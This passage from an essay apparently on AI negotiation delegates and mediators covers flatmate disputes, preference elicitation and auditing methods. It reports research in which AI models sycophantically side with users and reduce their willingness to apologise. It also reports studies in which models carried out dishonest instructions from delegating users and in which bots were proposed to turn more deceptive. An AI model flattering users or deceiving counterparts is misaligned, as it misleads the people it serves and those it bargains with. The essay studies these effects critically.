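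Uniformity also gives the provider power. If one company's delegates handle a million car purchases a year, an update that helps them negotiate $100 more off each price moves $100 million a year from sellers to buyers, and few sellers would notice. Competition authorities might object to such coordination. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, alleging that its software helped competing landlords align their rents, and sellers could make a similar complaint about buyers who all bargain through the same system.

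OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a related reason for caution. The company prefers a chain of command, in which developers and users direct the model within set limits. If models instead judged for themselves what is good for society, OpenAI would be ruling on morality very broadly. But the provider still has influence under a chain of command, because it chooses the default settings and many users won't change them. Under Anthropic's constitution, a business that builds a product on Claude can also restrict what its users may change, so a marketplace could offer Ben a delegate and prevent him from making it firmer.

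Mirroring wouldn't solve this problem, because the provider would still decide what counts as Ben's temperament and which parts of it to reproduce. It would also hold a record of how each user gives way under pressure. It would be better to apply the same limits to every delegate only where they protect other people, as bans on lies and threats do, and to publish the defaults for everything else and let principals change them. The drawback for people like Ana is that sellers have less reason to believe an adjustable delegate when it refuses to concede.

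## Mediating between two people in conflict

Suppose Ana and Ben share a flat, with eight months left on the lease. Ben has friends round until one in the morning on weeknights, and Ana gets up at six. She has mentioned it only once, apologetically. The flat has one parking space, which Ana uses a few times a month. Ben wants it and often says so. The table shows what each change would be worth to them, in dollars a month.

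| Agreement | Ana | Ben | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Ben gets the parking space | −$40 | +$100 | +$60 |
| Quiet after 11 on weeknights | +$150 | −$60 | +$90 |
| Both changes | +$110 | +$40 | +$150 |

If Ana and Ben ask an AI mediator for help, it has no single principal whose temperament it could copy. The only agreement here that leaves them both better off is to make both changes.

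### What goes wrong when a mediator adapts to each side

The mediator might try to suit both of them by being brisk with Ben, who likes to argue, and undemanding with Ana, who hates being pressed. Ben sends ten messages about the parking space, and Ana sends two polite lines. The mediator sums up the dispute as being about parking and suggests that Ben take the space, since he would use it more. Ben accepts. Ana writes, "I suppose that's fine," and the mediator, which has learned not to press her, records an agreement that leaves her $40 a month worse off and still unable to sleep.

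Human mediators have the same problem with framing. *Practice and Paradox* (Cobb and Rifkin, 1991) examines how people talk in mediation sessions. It argues that the first story told tends to frame the discussion, so the other party spends their turn answering it and never fully tells their own.

Ana's reply is also ambiguous. She may not mind losing the space, or she may be avoiding an argument. The mediator could ask each of them privately, before any joint discussion, what they would change if the other were certain to agree. Ana could then answer without risking an argument.

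A principal whose delegate misreads their silence may at least complain about the result, but if a mediator misreads Ana's silence in a dispute with Ben, Ben gains from the mistake and has no reason to point it out.

### Two delegates or one mediator

Suppose instead that Ana and Ben each send a delegate. Ana tells hers once, in private, that the noise is the worst thing about the flat. The delegate raises the noise and offers the parking space in return, without Ana being there. A mediator would save her much less work. *Habermolt*, a 2026 paper on AI representatives that deliberate for people, points out that with an AI mediator, participants must still read, write and return as the discussion develops.

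But delegates may miss the trade, because Ana's delegate has a reason to hide how little she uses the space, and Ben's has a reason to exaggerate how much he would miss his friends. Two delegates who bargain hard may also fail to agree, which would cost Ana and Ben a combined $150 a month. A mediator who hears both sides in confidence can see the trade at once.

Dividing the gain is harder for a mediator. The trade gives Ana $110 a month and Ben $40. Ben's delegate could reasonably ask Ana for another $35 a month, which would leave them even. A mediator can't press that demand for Ben without becoming his representative, so in this case Ben, the louder party, might miss having a delegate.

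### Whether neutrality forbids helping the quieter side

In 1981 the planning scholar Lawrence Susskind argued that mediators in environmental disputes should be accountable for the quality of the agreements they help to produce. According to Joseph Stulberg's reply, *Mediation Theory and Practice* (1981), Susskind wanted mediators to consider gains the parties have missed, long-term effects and precedents, and to ensure that agreements are fair. Susskind even endorsed mediators with "clout", who are publicly committed to a particular outcome and can move the parties towards it. Stulberg thought this was incompatible with the purpose of mediation.

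The best argument for helping Ana speak is that an open discussion already favours whoever argues more readily, so a mediator who treats Ana and Ben identically lets Ben set the agenda.

The best argument against this is that people confide in a mediator because the mediator has no stake in the result. Ben won't admit that he could live without weeknight guests if he thinks the mediator is working for Ana. The mediator may also be wrong about who is weaker. Ben is loud, but if only Ana's name is on the lease, she may be able to make him leave.

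A mediator's well-meant help can look like favouritism. In *Disputing neutrality when mediation empowerment is perceived as bias*, Garcia, Vise and Whitaker analysed a videotaped small-claims mediation in which one party accused the mediator of bias. They concluded that helping people express themselves, summarising their stories and attending to their emotions can seem biased if the mediator does them unequally. One session can't show how often this happens, but appearances matter to the profession. The Canadian Bar Association's model code, quoted in *Bridging the Theory-and-Practice Gap*, defines impartiality as "being and being seen as unbiased".

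Much of the disagreement disappears if the mediator helps people take part but doesn't choose the result. The American *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005) require impartiality, but also tell mediators to look for adjustments when someone has difficulty participating. Asking Ana and Ben the same private question meets both requirements. Telling Ana to hold out for quiet evenings would be coaching. *Must a Mediator Be Neutral?* (Stulberg, 2012) distinguishes mediators from people who use a mediator's skills without presenting themselves as mediators, and an AI that coached Ana would belong in the second group.

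The case is harder if Ana has already agreed to give up the space for nothing. Pointing out the trade would then add $90 a month to their combined gain but leave Ben $60 a month worse off than under the deal he just won. If the mediator raises the trade before anyone has accepted anything, both gain compared with no change. So an AI mediator should collect private answers first, and tell both sides that it does this in every dispute. Kluwer Mediation Blog's *Is mediator neutrality holding us back in conflict resolution* (2025) similarly recommends that mediators disclose possible biases so that the parties can allow for them.

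### AI that takes the user's side

A delegate usually hears only one side of a quarrel, and AI models tend to agree with the person telling the story. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with people on 11,587 queries and statements. The models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time.

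Cheng and colleagues then tested how such endorsement affects people. In two experiments, 1,605 participants imagined being in a dispute of this kind and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their actions. In a third, 800 participants spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with an affirming or a disapproving model.

In the live conversations, people who had talked to the affirming model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the imagined disputes, willingness was 21 to 28 percent lower. When participants wrote to the other person, 50 percent of those who had received affirmation apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of those who had received criticism.

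Participants nevertheless rated the affirming replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, trusted the affirming model more, and were more likely to say they would use it again.

These experiments had no neutral condition because people often took "neutral" replies as approval, so the differences combine the effects of flattery and criticism. Personality did not significantly change the effect on people's judgments, so Ana may be as susceptible as Ben. But in all the imagined disputes, the participant was the one in the wrong. Ana may need someone to tell her that wanting to sleep is reasonable, and the experiments didn't test whether affirmation helps people who give way too easily.

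The results suggest that mirroring Ben is risky. He has to brief a delegate before it can argue as he would. If it agrees with him that Ana is being precious about the noise, he may become surer of that and give it less flexible instructions, which it then carries out. He would probably also rate it highly, so his satisfaction is poor evidence that it serves him. Cheng and colleagues studied advice, not delegates, so this is an inference. A delegate could also argue Ben's case to Ana while telling him privately where it is weak, as a good lawyer would.

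Making the delegate sound less friendly probably wouldn't help, since a warm or machine-like tone made no significant difference to people's willingness to repair the relationship. It might help if the mediator rewrote Ana's and Ben's accounts in the third person before assessing them. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) reports, from a small dataset, that models often supported users who described a problem with a boss or teacher in the first person, but took a more detached view of third-person accounts. The study didn't test this in mediation.

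Models sometimes encourage conversation rather than a fight. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compares four models' advice with the most popular human replies to 11,565 Reddit posts about relationships. When one poster described a partner who tracked her location and restricted her friendships, the top human reply called it abuse and told her to leave. One model suggested that she talk openly about her feelings. The same model might therefore approve of Ben's conduct when he describes it and advise Ana to keep talking when she needs to move out.

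### Experiments with AI mediators

The best-known early system is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2024. People wrote down their views on a political question. One language model drafted group statements, and another predicted how strongly each person would endorse them. Participants then criticised a draft, and the system revised it. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), just over 56 percent of participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) adds that groups were less divided afterwards and that the revised statements gave minority views more than their proportional weight.

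Everyone wrote an opinion, so even quiet participants contributed to the discussion. But agreeing on a statement about public policy is easier than deciding who gives up a parking space. The political theorist Volpe, cited in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, also objects to making consensus the goal of deliberation.

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) studied a dispute closer to Ana and Ben's. In their experiment, 164 people each played a seller quarreling with an AI buyer over a basketball jersey, a refund and two hostile reviews. Each seller had an AI mediator based on GPT-5, a human mediator recruited online, or no mediator.

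| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47% |
| None | 59 | 54% |
| Untrained human | 50 | 58% |

These differences could easily be due to chance. A clearer result was that the sellers' negative emotion fell from 0.24 to 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1, after the AI mediator's messages, while the human mediators produced no significant change. The AI suggested a trade-off at 38 percent of its opportunities, compared with 7 percent for the humans. When the two sides had different priorities, the AI seemed to help them gain more together, although that result fell just short of statistical significance.

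The mediators could see how much each side cared about every issue, but Ana's mediator would first have to get her to say that the noise matters. Calming people down can also be unfair to them. If Ana finally loses her temper over the noise, a mediator that soothes her may remove the only sign of how much she minds.

Ben's anger may also serve him worse here than when buying a car. Hale and Gratch cite research showing that anger wins concessions in deal-making but often provokes anger in disputes. They also cite a study of online mediation in which the response to anger depended on how vulnerable the other person was, so Ana might give way where someone else would respond angrily.

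A mediator also has to know when to step in. *CC-Mediation* (2026), a test built on conflicts between people from different cultures, reports that current models identified the right turn to step in less than 33 percent of the time. The models relied too much on where a message came in the conversation.

Preparing people separately may suit Ana better. Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, had students prepare for a dispute with flatmates over chores, guests and quiet hours. Twenty talked to an AI system and 18 to a professional mediator, for about ten minutes each. The AI's average error in inferring the students' preferences was about a third smaller than the mediators'. But 37 percent of its messages affirmed the student, compared with 19 percent of the mediators'. Afterwards the issues mattered slightly more to students who had talked to the AI and slightly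 less to those who had talked to a person, which suggests the AI made compromise harder.

Bergen and Kraus then told the system to challenge vague answers and ask what the flatmates might think. With 22 new students, affirmation fell to 17 percent and confidence in negotiating still rose, but the increase in trust was no longer significant. The samples were small, and nobody went on to negotiate. Bergen and Kraus plan to prepare all the parties to a dispute separately and give the reports to a human mediator. That would let Ana bring up the noise before Ben set the agenda.

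None of these experiments with people reports how results differed between avoidant and combative parties. The closest evidence is a simulation by Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, which turned 330 Chinese civil disputes into conversations between AI agents and assigned some of the agents a conflict style. It scored satisfaction from 0 to 100.

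| Assigned style | Agreement, one party has it | Agreement, all have it | Satisfaction, all have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 82% | 55 |
| Competing | 29% | 11% | 35 |
| Avoiding | 54% | 37% | 45 |
| Accommodating | 88% | 97% | 53 |
| Collaborating | 93% | 99% | 61 |

Accommodating agents nearly always reached agreement but were no more satisfied than agents with no assigned style. Chen and colleagues call this surface-level consensus. A developer who judged a mediator by its agreement rate would miss this problem. The figures combine all the parties to a dispute, so they don't show what an accommodating party loses to a competing one. Simulated disputants also may not behave like people.

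### What lawyers report about settlement talks

Lawyers say clients' use of AI is making some cases harder to settle. In Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks* (November 2026), they blame unrealistic expectations, inaccurate or irrelevant case law, and clients who second-guess their advice. *More lawyers tackle client AI use before beginning work* (Robert, 2026) contains similar accounts. Patrick McEuen, director of operations at an Ohio law firm, said some clients expect the outcome an AI gave them even when it contradicts their lawyer.

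This evidence is lawyers' testimony rather than measurement. Lawyers have a professional interest in clients trusting them over a chatbot, and they don't meet people whom an AI persuaded to settle without a lawyer. But the mechanism they describe is plausible. Suppose a trial would cost each side $10,000 and both expect the court to award $50,000. Any settlement between $40,000 and $60,000 is better for both than a trial. If one AI convinces the claimant to expect $65,000 and another convinces the defendant to expect $40,000, the claimant will take no less than $55,000 and the defendant will pay no more than $50,000, so they won't settle.

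In *Creating Convergence* (1997), Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff had people negotiate over a damages claim. When participants first considered the weaknesses of their own case, 4 percent of pairs failed to settle, compared with 35 percent otherwise. This suggests that a delegate could help by asking Ben to consider the weaknesses of his own case before it contacts Ana.

AI may also help people settle disputes. The Harvard Program on Negotiation's *AI Mediation* describes a lease dispute in which the landlord wanted $550,000 and the guarantor offered $120,000. The mediator, Myer Sankary, got a figure of $275,000 from ChatGPT and kept it secret, but both sides agreed to accept it if they remained deadlocked. They resumed talks and settled at $270,000. The risk of being bound by an unknown figure may have been the main reason they settled, regardless of who chose the figure.

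### Living with the agreement

Ben will probably never see the car seller again, but he will keep seeing Ana at breakfast. Suppose his delegate's contemptuous messages win him an extra $30 a month, or $240 over the rest of the lease. If Ana then stops taking in his parcels and lending him things, and those favours are worth $40 a month to him, he loses $320 over the same period. Even if Ben doesn't care about her feelings, he would do better with a courteous delegate.

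How people feel about a negotiation can matter long afterwards. In *Getting Off on the Right Foot* (2009), Curhan, Elfenbein and Kilduff followed MBA graduates who had negotiated job offers. Those who felt better about the negotiation were more satisfied with their jobs a year later and less inclined to leave. The economic terms they had won had no apparent effect. The recent AI experiments didn't track relationships for that long. Hale and Gratch's sellers had no further dealings with the buyer, and Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do.

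Some parts of a settlement also need the principals themselves. A delegate can agree that Ben will apologise for the noise, but the apology is worth little to Ana if he doesn't know about it or doesn't mean it. Ben and Ana each need to know what their delegate said and promised, because the other may bring it up later.

Ana may also struggle to enforce a deal if her delegate bargains more firmly than she can. Suppose it gets her the trade, but Ben has friends round again the following Tuesday, and she is unlikely to confront him. Giving up the parking space costs her $40 a month, and how much of the $150 benefit she gets depends on how often Ben keeps his word. If he keeps it less than about 27 percent of the time, she is worse off than before. A delegate that accounted for this would ask for a term that enforces itself, such as Ana getting the parking space back for a month whenever Ben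 breaks the rule.

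## Finding out what people want from a delegate and checking that they get it

A delegate that asks Ana why she bargains softly will usually serve her better than one that guesses, but her answer depends on how and when it asks. Researchers knew about this problem before language models could negotiate. In *When Will Negotiation Agents Be Able to Represent Us?* (2017), Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues asked why hardly anyone used automated negotiators outside laboratories, although researchers had built many capable ones. The obstacles they described included learning what users want without exhausting their patience, and persuading users to trust the result. Language models now let Ana explain herself in ordinary sentences, but they haven't made her answers more reliable.

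### Ways of asking, and how each can mislead

The quickest method is to ask Ana how she wants her delegate to bargain, perhaps with a choice of "friendly", "balanced" or "firm". These words have no fixed meaning, so Ana and Ben could both pick "balanced" and expect different messages. The question also lets Ana ask for friendliness without considering how much money it might cost her, or for firmness without considering the seller. People also tend to give answers that reflect well on them. Ana has probably heard that women should negotiate more, and Ben may not like to call himself aggressive.

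An interview lets the delegate ask what an answer means. When Rowan asked for an exasperated cowboy in Anthropic's Project Deal, Claude asked how dramatic the cowboy should be, and Rowan said really dramatic. But Claude had first called the idea "such a creative and specific request", and praise like that can encourage people to exaggerate. An interviewer can also suggest the answer. If the delegate asks, "Shall I be firm but friendly?", Ana will probably say yes, because contradicting an interviewer is a small conflict too. Her meaning can also change when a model turns the conversation into instructions. "I don't want to be difficult" could become "accept reasonable offers quickly", so Ana should read the instructions too.

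Sample transcripts let a developer ask people what temperament they want without relying on vague words. Ana could read two negotiations with the same seller, one soft and one firm, and say which she would prefer to have sent on her behalf. Both should end at the same price and be about the same length, or she may simply choose the cheaper car or the better prose. The developer should also vary which transcript comes first. Ana also reads as a spectator, and that bias is harder to remove. A firm reply may look reasonable to her in a stranger's negotiation but horrify her when it goes out under her own name, while Ben may enjoy reading an insulting transcript that he would regret sending.

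Ana can react to what the delegate actually did only after the deal, when she also knows how it turned out. Baron and Hershey showed in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988) that people judge the same decision more favourably if it ends well. Ana also sees only one result, and according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, people with weaker agents in Project Deal didn't realise they were losing out. A satisfaction score would combine her opinions of the price and the delegate's manner with her relief that the deal is over. It would be more useful to ask which messages she wishes the delegate hadn't sent, because the delegate can apply that answer next time.

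### Putting a price on goodwill

A priced trade-off asks how much money Ana would give up for something else she cares about. Suppose the delegate asks whether she would rather pay $20,000 to a seller who ends up annoyed or $20,100 to one who ends up content. She chooses the content seller. She does so again at $20,200, but at $20,500 she prefers the cheaper deal, and at $20,300 she can't decide. The two deals are then equally good for her, so the seller's goodwill is worth

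20,300 − 20,000 = $300

A second question can reveal the strain. Suppose Ana has no delegate and must either bargain firmly herself to get the car for $20,000 or bargain softly and pay more. She would pay up to $21,500 to avoid being firm. Only $300 of the extra $1,500 is for the seller's sake, so the other $1,200 is due to the strain of taking part.

Clara, who feels no strain, names $21,500 both times, so we can distinguish her from Ana by their answers, though we couldn't by their purchases. If Ana expects to lie awake worrying about what the delegate is writing, her answer to the question about a delegate will rightly be higher than $20,300.

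Irrelevant numbers can distort such answers. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec had students write down the last two digits of their social security numbers and then bid for consumer goods. Students whose digits were in the highest fifth bid an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the lowest fifth bid $16. If Ana's delegate starts at $20,100 and works up, she may stop at a lower figure than if it starts at $21,000 and works down. The coffee mug experiment suggests that she will also ask more for giving up the seller's goodwill than she would pay to get it. And because the money in these questions is imaginary, she loses nothing by giving generous answers.

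The delegate can ask in both directions to see whether the bias matters. Suppose Ana values the goodwill lost through firm bargaining at $220 when asked one way and $500 when asked the other. On the earlier figures, firm bargaining is best for her if that loss is worth between $200 and $1,000 to her, assuming that hard bargaining always causes three times as much ill feeling. Firm bargaining is therefore best on either answer. If she had said $150 and $350, hard bargaining would be best on the first answer and firm bargaining on the second. The delegate should then show her the conflict and let her choose, because averaging the two answers would hide it.

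### How the setting changes what people ask for

People give an agent different instructions from the ones they would follow themselves, and experiments disagree about whether the instructions are better or worse.

De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018), in *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented by autonomous machines*, found that people were fairer when they acted through an agent. One task was the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. People who programmed an agent to make the proposal offered more than people who made it themselves. In another experiment, people who had to set out their decisions in advance became fairer even without an agent. De Melo and colleagues concluded that planning ahead leads people to take a broader view and rely on social norms.

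Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, got less encouraging results when they asked about deception, using a list of negotiating tactics that included expressing sympathy, making extreme opening demands and faking anger to win concessions. Young (2020), in *We're more willing to use deceptive tactics*, describes how 741 people imagined negotiating for something important, such as a house or a car, either themselves or through a bot they would program. Those with a bot approved of more deception. The difference came mainly from inexperienced negotiators, since experienced ones were comfortable with questionable tactics either way. In a second study, people with worse experiences of negotiating were also more willing to deceive.

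In the last of these studies, 190 people chose tactics for an agent, negotiated for ten minutes against a bot, and then chose again. The bots were nice or nasty in tone (the warmth scale) and tough or fair in their demands (the dominance scale), but none used deception. Negotiating against a tough bot made people more willing to deceive and negotiating against a fair one made them less willing, while the bot's tone had no effect.

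Köbis and colleagues (2025) measured actual cheating in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants saw a die roll and earned more by reporting a higher number. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the roll themselves, compared with about three quarters when they had to give a machine an explicit rule for each possible roll, and 12 to 16 percent when they only had to set a goal on a scale from accuracy to profit. In related experiments, language models carried out fully dishonest instructions much more often than human agents did, although explicit prohibitions made the models do so less often.

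Fairness and honesty are different, which explains part of the disagreement. Ana could want an even split and still let her delegate bluff to get it. The victims also differed, since an unfair offer in the ultimatum game takes money from another participant, while a false report of a die roll takes it from the researchers, and people may feel less guilty about that.

The experiments also differed in how explicit people had to be. Someone who programs an offer has to look at the number, while someone who moves a slider towards profit can benefit from cheating without asking for it. This can't be the whole explanation, because Mell's list named the deceptive tactics openly and inexperienced people still accepted more of them from a bot. Perhaps they did so because they wouldn't have to tell the lie themselves. Many of them were also only imagining a purchase, so approving of a tactic had no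 consequences.

Developers should be particularly wary of the slider. A setting that runs from "considerate" to "maximum savings" is convenient, but it closely resembles the one that most of Köbis's participants cheated with. Ben could push it to "maximum savings" without considering whether his delegate may invent a rival offer. Asking him separately whether the delegate may make false claims would make him decide, unless the provider has already ruled them out.

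According to Young, Mell and colleagues suggest programming bots to become more deceptive when they meet a tough negotiator, because users will otherwise be dissatisfied. They are probably right about what users will want at that moment. But this programming lets ten frustrating minutes overrule the instructions people gave beforehand, and a fair opponent would have made them less willing to deceive. Before the seller's first message arrives, Ben should settle what his delegate may say. If he later wants to allow a lie mid-argument, the delegate has the same reason to wait as when he orders it to break off the talks.

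### How much control people want to keep

Ana may not want a delegate. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, with each colour worth a different, private amount to each player. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help. An adviser suggested moves, a coach commented on moves the player had planned, and a delegate made moves that the player couldn't change. All three ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and players could decline the help on any turn.

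The table shows which kind of help people said they would choose if they played again. It also shows how much more of the possible surplus their groups captured than groups without AI, which captured 53.7 percent.

| Help available | Would choose it again | Change in share of surplus captured |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44.0% | +0.6 points |
| Coach | 15.2% | +2.6 points |
| Delegate | 19.3% | +8.4 points |
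| None | 21.4% | – |

Groups did best with delegates, but most people didn't want one. The gain is only suggestive, because it was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.10), and the groups without AI came from an earlier experiment. A plausible explanation for the gain is that the delegates proposed large, uneven trades that benefited both sides, while people who got similar suggestions from the adviser sent them unchanged only 71 percent of the time, and their edits made the trades more ordinary.

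The mismatch between preference and performance that Zhu and colleagues describe may not mean that the players were making a mistake. In the games with delegates, players who wrote all their own offers gained slightly more than those who let the delegate write some, since they too received the delegates' generous proposals. Each player could therefore do well by leaving the delegating to others. Players also had little money to lose by keeping control, since the average bonus was only $4.50. Zhu and colleagues had deliberately not told players that the AI played better than most humans, so some players may have wanted control only because they doubted its ability.

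The reasons people gave are more useful for designing a delegate than the totals. One player liked the adviser because "I still have full control", while another chose the delegate because "I prefer that someone else make the decision". The second player sounds more like Ana, although the experiment didn't measure temperament. Players also exchanged chips without writing messages, so their manner wasn't at stake the way Ana's is when a delegate writes to a seller in her name.

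When a delegate was available, players used it for 49 percent of their offers but only 26 percent of their replies to other people's offers. Ana might similarly let her delegate make offers freely but want to approve the final price, even though a seller who knows this has a reason to hold out for more.

### Turning the answers into a mandate

Suppose the delegate has asked Ana and Ben about money, manner and control. Their mandates might look like this.

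| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | A low price, then the winter tyres; the seller's goodwill is worth $300 | A low price, and the tyres if they save him money |
| Limits | Agree to anything up to $20,500 without asking; never pay more than $22,000 | The same |
| Manner | Courteous and unhurried, with no false claims | Blunt but without insults, with no false claims |
| When to ask | Any price above $20,500, a fault in the car, or a seller she knows | Any price above $20,500, a fault in the car, or (after an hour's wait) an order to break off talks |

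The two $20,500 lines stop a delegate from treating its principal's maximum price as the target. Without them, a delegate told "never pay more than $22,000" could easily offer $21,900.

The delegate also has to know how to use the $300 figure. Suppose the seller has asked for $20,400, and pressing for another $200 off would raise the chance of annoying her from 20 to 60 percent. The expected cost to Ana is 0.4 × 300 = $120, which is less than the $200 she could save, so the delegate should press. If it could get only another $100 off for the same risk, it should stop. The delegate is guessing at these chances, though, and may guess badly. Ana might prefer a rule she can check, such as "don't push again once she has said no twice".

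Each line of the document should show whether it came from Ana's own words, the delegate's inference or the provider's default. That matters more than whether she signs it. If the delegate inferred "dislikes pressure" from her apologetic emails, she can strike it out. The inference should never override something she said directly.

More questions would make the mandate more accurate, but Ana will put up with only so many. The earlier comparison helps decide which are worth asking. If half of soft bargainers are like Ana and half like Clara, asking them why they bargain softly gains $250 more per buyer than making every delegate firm. That easily justifies two minutes of Ana's time, but the same question wouldn't be worth asking before she buys a $12 lamp.

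### Checking what the delegate has learned

The simplest check is whether the delegate can predict choices it hasn't seen. Ana makes, say, 25 choices between possible deals. The delegate learns from 15 of them and predicts the other 10.

Project Swap's ranking of books tested agents in roughly this way. On average, the agents put 61 percent of pairs in the right order. Anthropic called this surprisingly good for a five-minute chat, although guessing would get 50 percent. The result is equivalent to a rank correlation of 0.22, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement.

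That average is better evidence about the method than about any one agent. With some 200 participants, luck can't explain it, so an agent clearly learns something from a short chat. But if Ana's own agent scored 61 percent, she couldn't conclude that it knew anything about her taste, because a random ranking of ten books gets at least 61 percent of the pairs right about one time in five. By the usual statistical standards, it would take about 160 separate choices to distinguish 61 percent accuracy from guessing for one person, which is more than anyone would sit through. For an agent that was right 80 percent of the time, about 20 would be enough.

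The score also needs two baselines besides guessing. One is a rule that predicts Ana will choose what most people would, because a delegate that can't beat it has learned nothing specific to her. The other is how consistently Ana answers the same questions. If she makes the same choices only 85 percent of the time when asked again a month later, a delegate that scores 80 percent is doing very well.

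Books are also an easy test in that every mistake counts the same. With the car, the delegate does no harm if it confuses two deals that Ana finds almost equally good, but it could do harm if it assumes she would happily lose the car to save $100. The developer should report both how many mistakes the delegate made and how much harm they would have done her.

### Checking how the delegate bargains

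A delegate can understand Ana and still bargain badly, or in a manner she would hate. The developer can check by replaying a negotiation from the seller's first message with a firmer or softer version of the delegate, keeping Ana's limits, the car and the seller's instructions the same. Suppose 50 replays with the soft version average $21,000 with 2 failures, and 50 with the firm version average $20,100 with 5 failures. Ana can then see how her manner affects the price and the chance of failure, which a single real deal could not show her.

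The real seller would remember the first conversation, so an AI has to play her in the replay. The $900 difference is therefore what firmness would save against that AI. The developer should try several models in the role and give them different limits and manners. Ana has some reason to expect firmness to help against a person if it helps against all of them, but if it helps only against the most accommodating one, the result mainly shows how that model behaves.

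Ana cares about more than price, so she should also judge transcripts without seeing it. The developer blanks out the numbers, mixes the delegate's transcript with others written in different manners, and asks which ones she would be content to have sent in her name. This counters the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found, since she can't judge a rude message more favorably because it saved her $800. Including one transcript twice would show how consistent her judgments are.

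Even with the numbers blanked out, a seller's delight gives away that the price was high. Firmness can also seem unreasonable to a reader who can't see that the seller was asking $3,000 too much. Ana should therefore judge the transcripts a second time with the prices showing. If she then accepts a message she had disliked, she isn't necessarily being inconsistent, because she may think $800 is worth some awkwardness. Asking her to choose between specific amounts of money and less awkward messages can establish how much awkwardness she would accept.

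### An audit that changes only the writing style

The remaining check tests whether Ana gets a worse price because of how she writes, which neither she nor her delegate intends. The auditor writes two versions of one set of instructions, with identical goals, limits and permitted manner. The hesitant one begins, "Sorry to be a nuisance, but could you try to get the price down?", and the blunt one begins, "Get the price down." The auditor gives each version to the same delegate, which bargains with the same range of AI sellers. The car-dealership study, in which every buyer followed the same script, had a similar design.

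Prices vary from one run to the next, so the auditor has to know how many runs are enough. The number for each style is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ gap)²

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5 percent level, which means accepting a 5 percent chance of reporting a gap when there is none. The 0.84 comes from wanting 80 percent power, an 80 percent chance of finding the gap if it exists. The 2 is there because both averages are uncertain. Suppose prices have a standard deviation of $900 and the auditor wants to detect a gap of $200. Then the standard deviation is 4.5 times the gap, and

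*n* = 2 × 7.85 × 20.25 ≈ 318

The auditor needs 318 replays in each style, or 636 in total. Detecting a difference half as large, $100, takes four times as many, or about 1,270 per style. Software can run these replays in an afternoon, but a law firm could never repeat the same case 636 times.

The auditor can reduce the number by having both styles face the same sellers. If the two prices in each pair then have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of their difference halves and 159 pairs are enough. The auditor must count each failed negotiation as a purchase from the dealer at $22,000. Otherwise a style that often loses the car would look better than it is.

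A larger danger is relying on a single pair of texts. Running one apologetic paragraph 318 times shows the effect of that paragraph, but another apologetic paragraph might have a different effect. It would be better to collect instructions from a hundred people, rewrite each set in both styles, and run every version a few times. Somebody who doesn't know the purpose of the audit should check that the rewriting hasn't changed the meaning, because "could you try" may sound to some readers like permission to give up.

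That objection also limits what the audit can prove. If Ana's hesitation expresses a wish for gentle bargaining, a delegate that ignores it is failing her. The audit works only if both versions state the desired manner outright, so that their style gives no further information about it. Any remaining gap is then hard to defend. Even if the measured gap is zero, Ana's apologies could still be costing her $100, because with 318 replays per style the margin of error is about $140 in either direction.

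### Why simulated users are a poor substitute for real ones

The available comparisons with real people suggest that having a language model play Ana would give misleading results. It would make all of this much cheaper, since a developer could prompt thousands of models to be "very agreeable" or "very disagreeable" and see which delegate suited each.

In *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?*, Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues compared 248 conversations between people role-playing a dispute over a basketball jersey with conversations between AI models in the same role-play. They drew the models' Big Five profiles from the same distribution as the people's. No personality trait predicted how well the people did, but agreeableness lowered the scores of all three models tested (GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Neurotic people were less likely to accept an offer, and those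 facing them were more likely to, but none of the models reproduced these effects.

The models also differed from each other. When the other side had said nothing hostile or demanding, people replied with a threat or an appeal to their rights 23 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for Claude and 42 percent for GPT-4o mini. A developer could therefore make the same simulated dispute look more or less hostile by changing the model.

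These are old models, and newer ones may imitate people better. The human sample may also have been too small to reveal a modest effect, and Barry and Friedman found that agreeable people lose money in some kinds of bargaining. But if simulated people exaggerate the effect, a developer who tests delegates on a simulated Ana will overestimate how much her temperament costs her and be too quick to correct for it.

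*Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (Cohen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast between 2,000 simulations and 290 people. In one task, a job candidate negotiated salary and starting date with an AI hiring manager. When a model played the candidate, personality dominated the results, and agreeable candidates won fewer points. When people played the candidate, the AI's characteristics mattered more, especially whether it revealed some of its reasoning.

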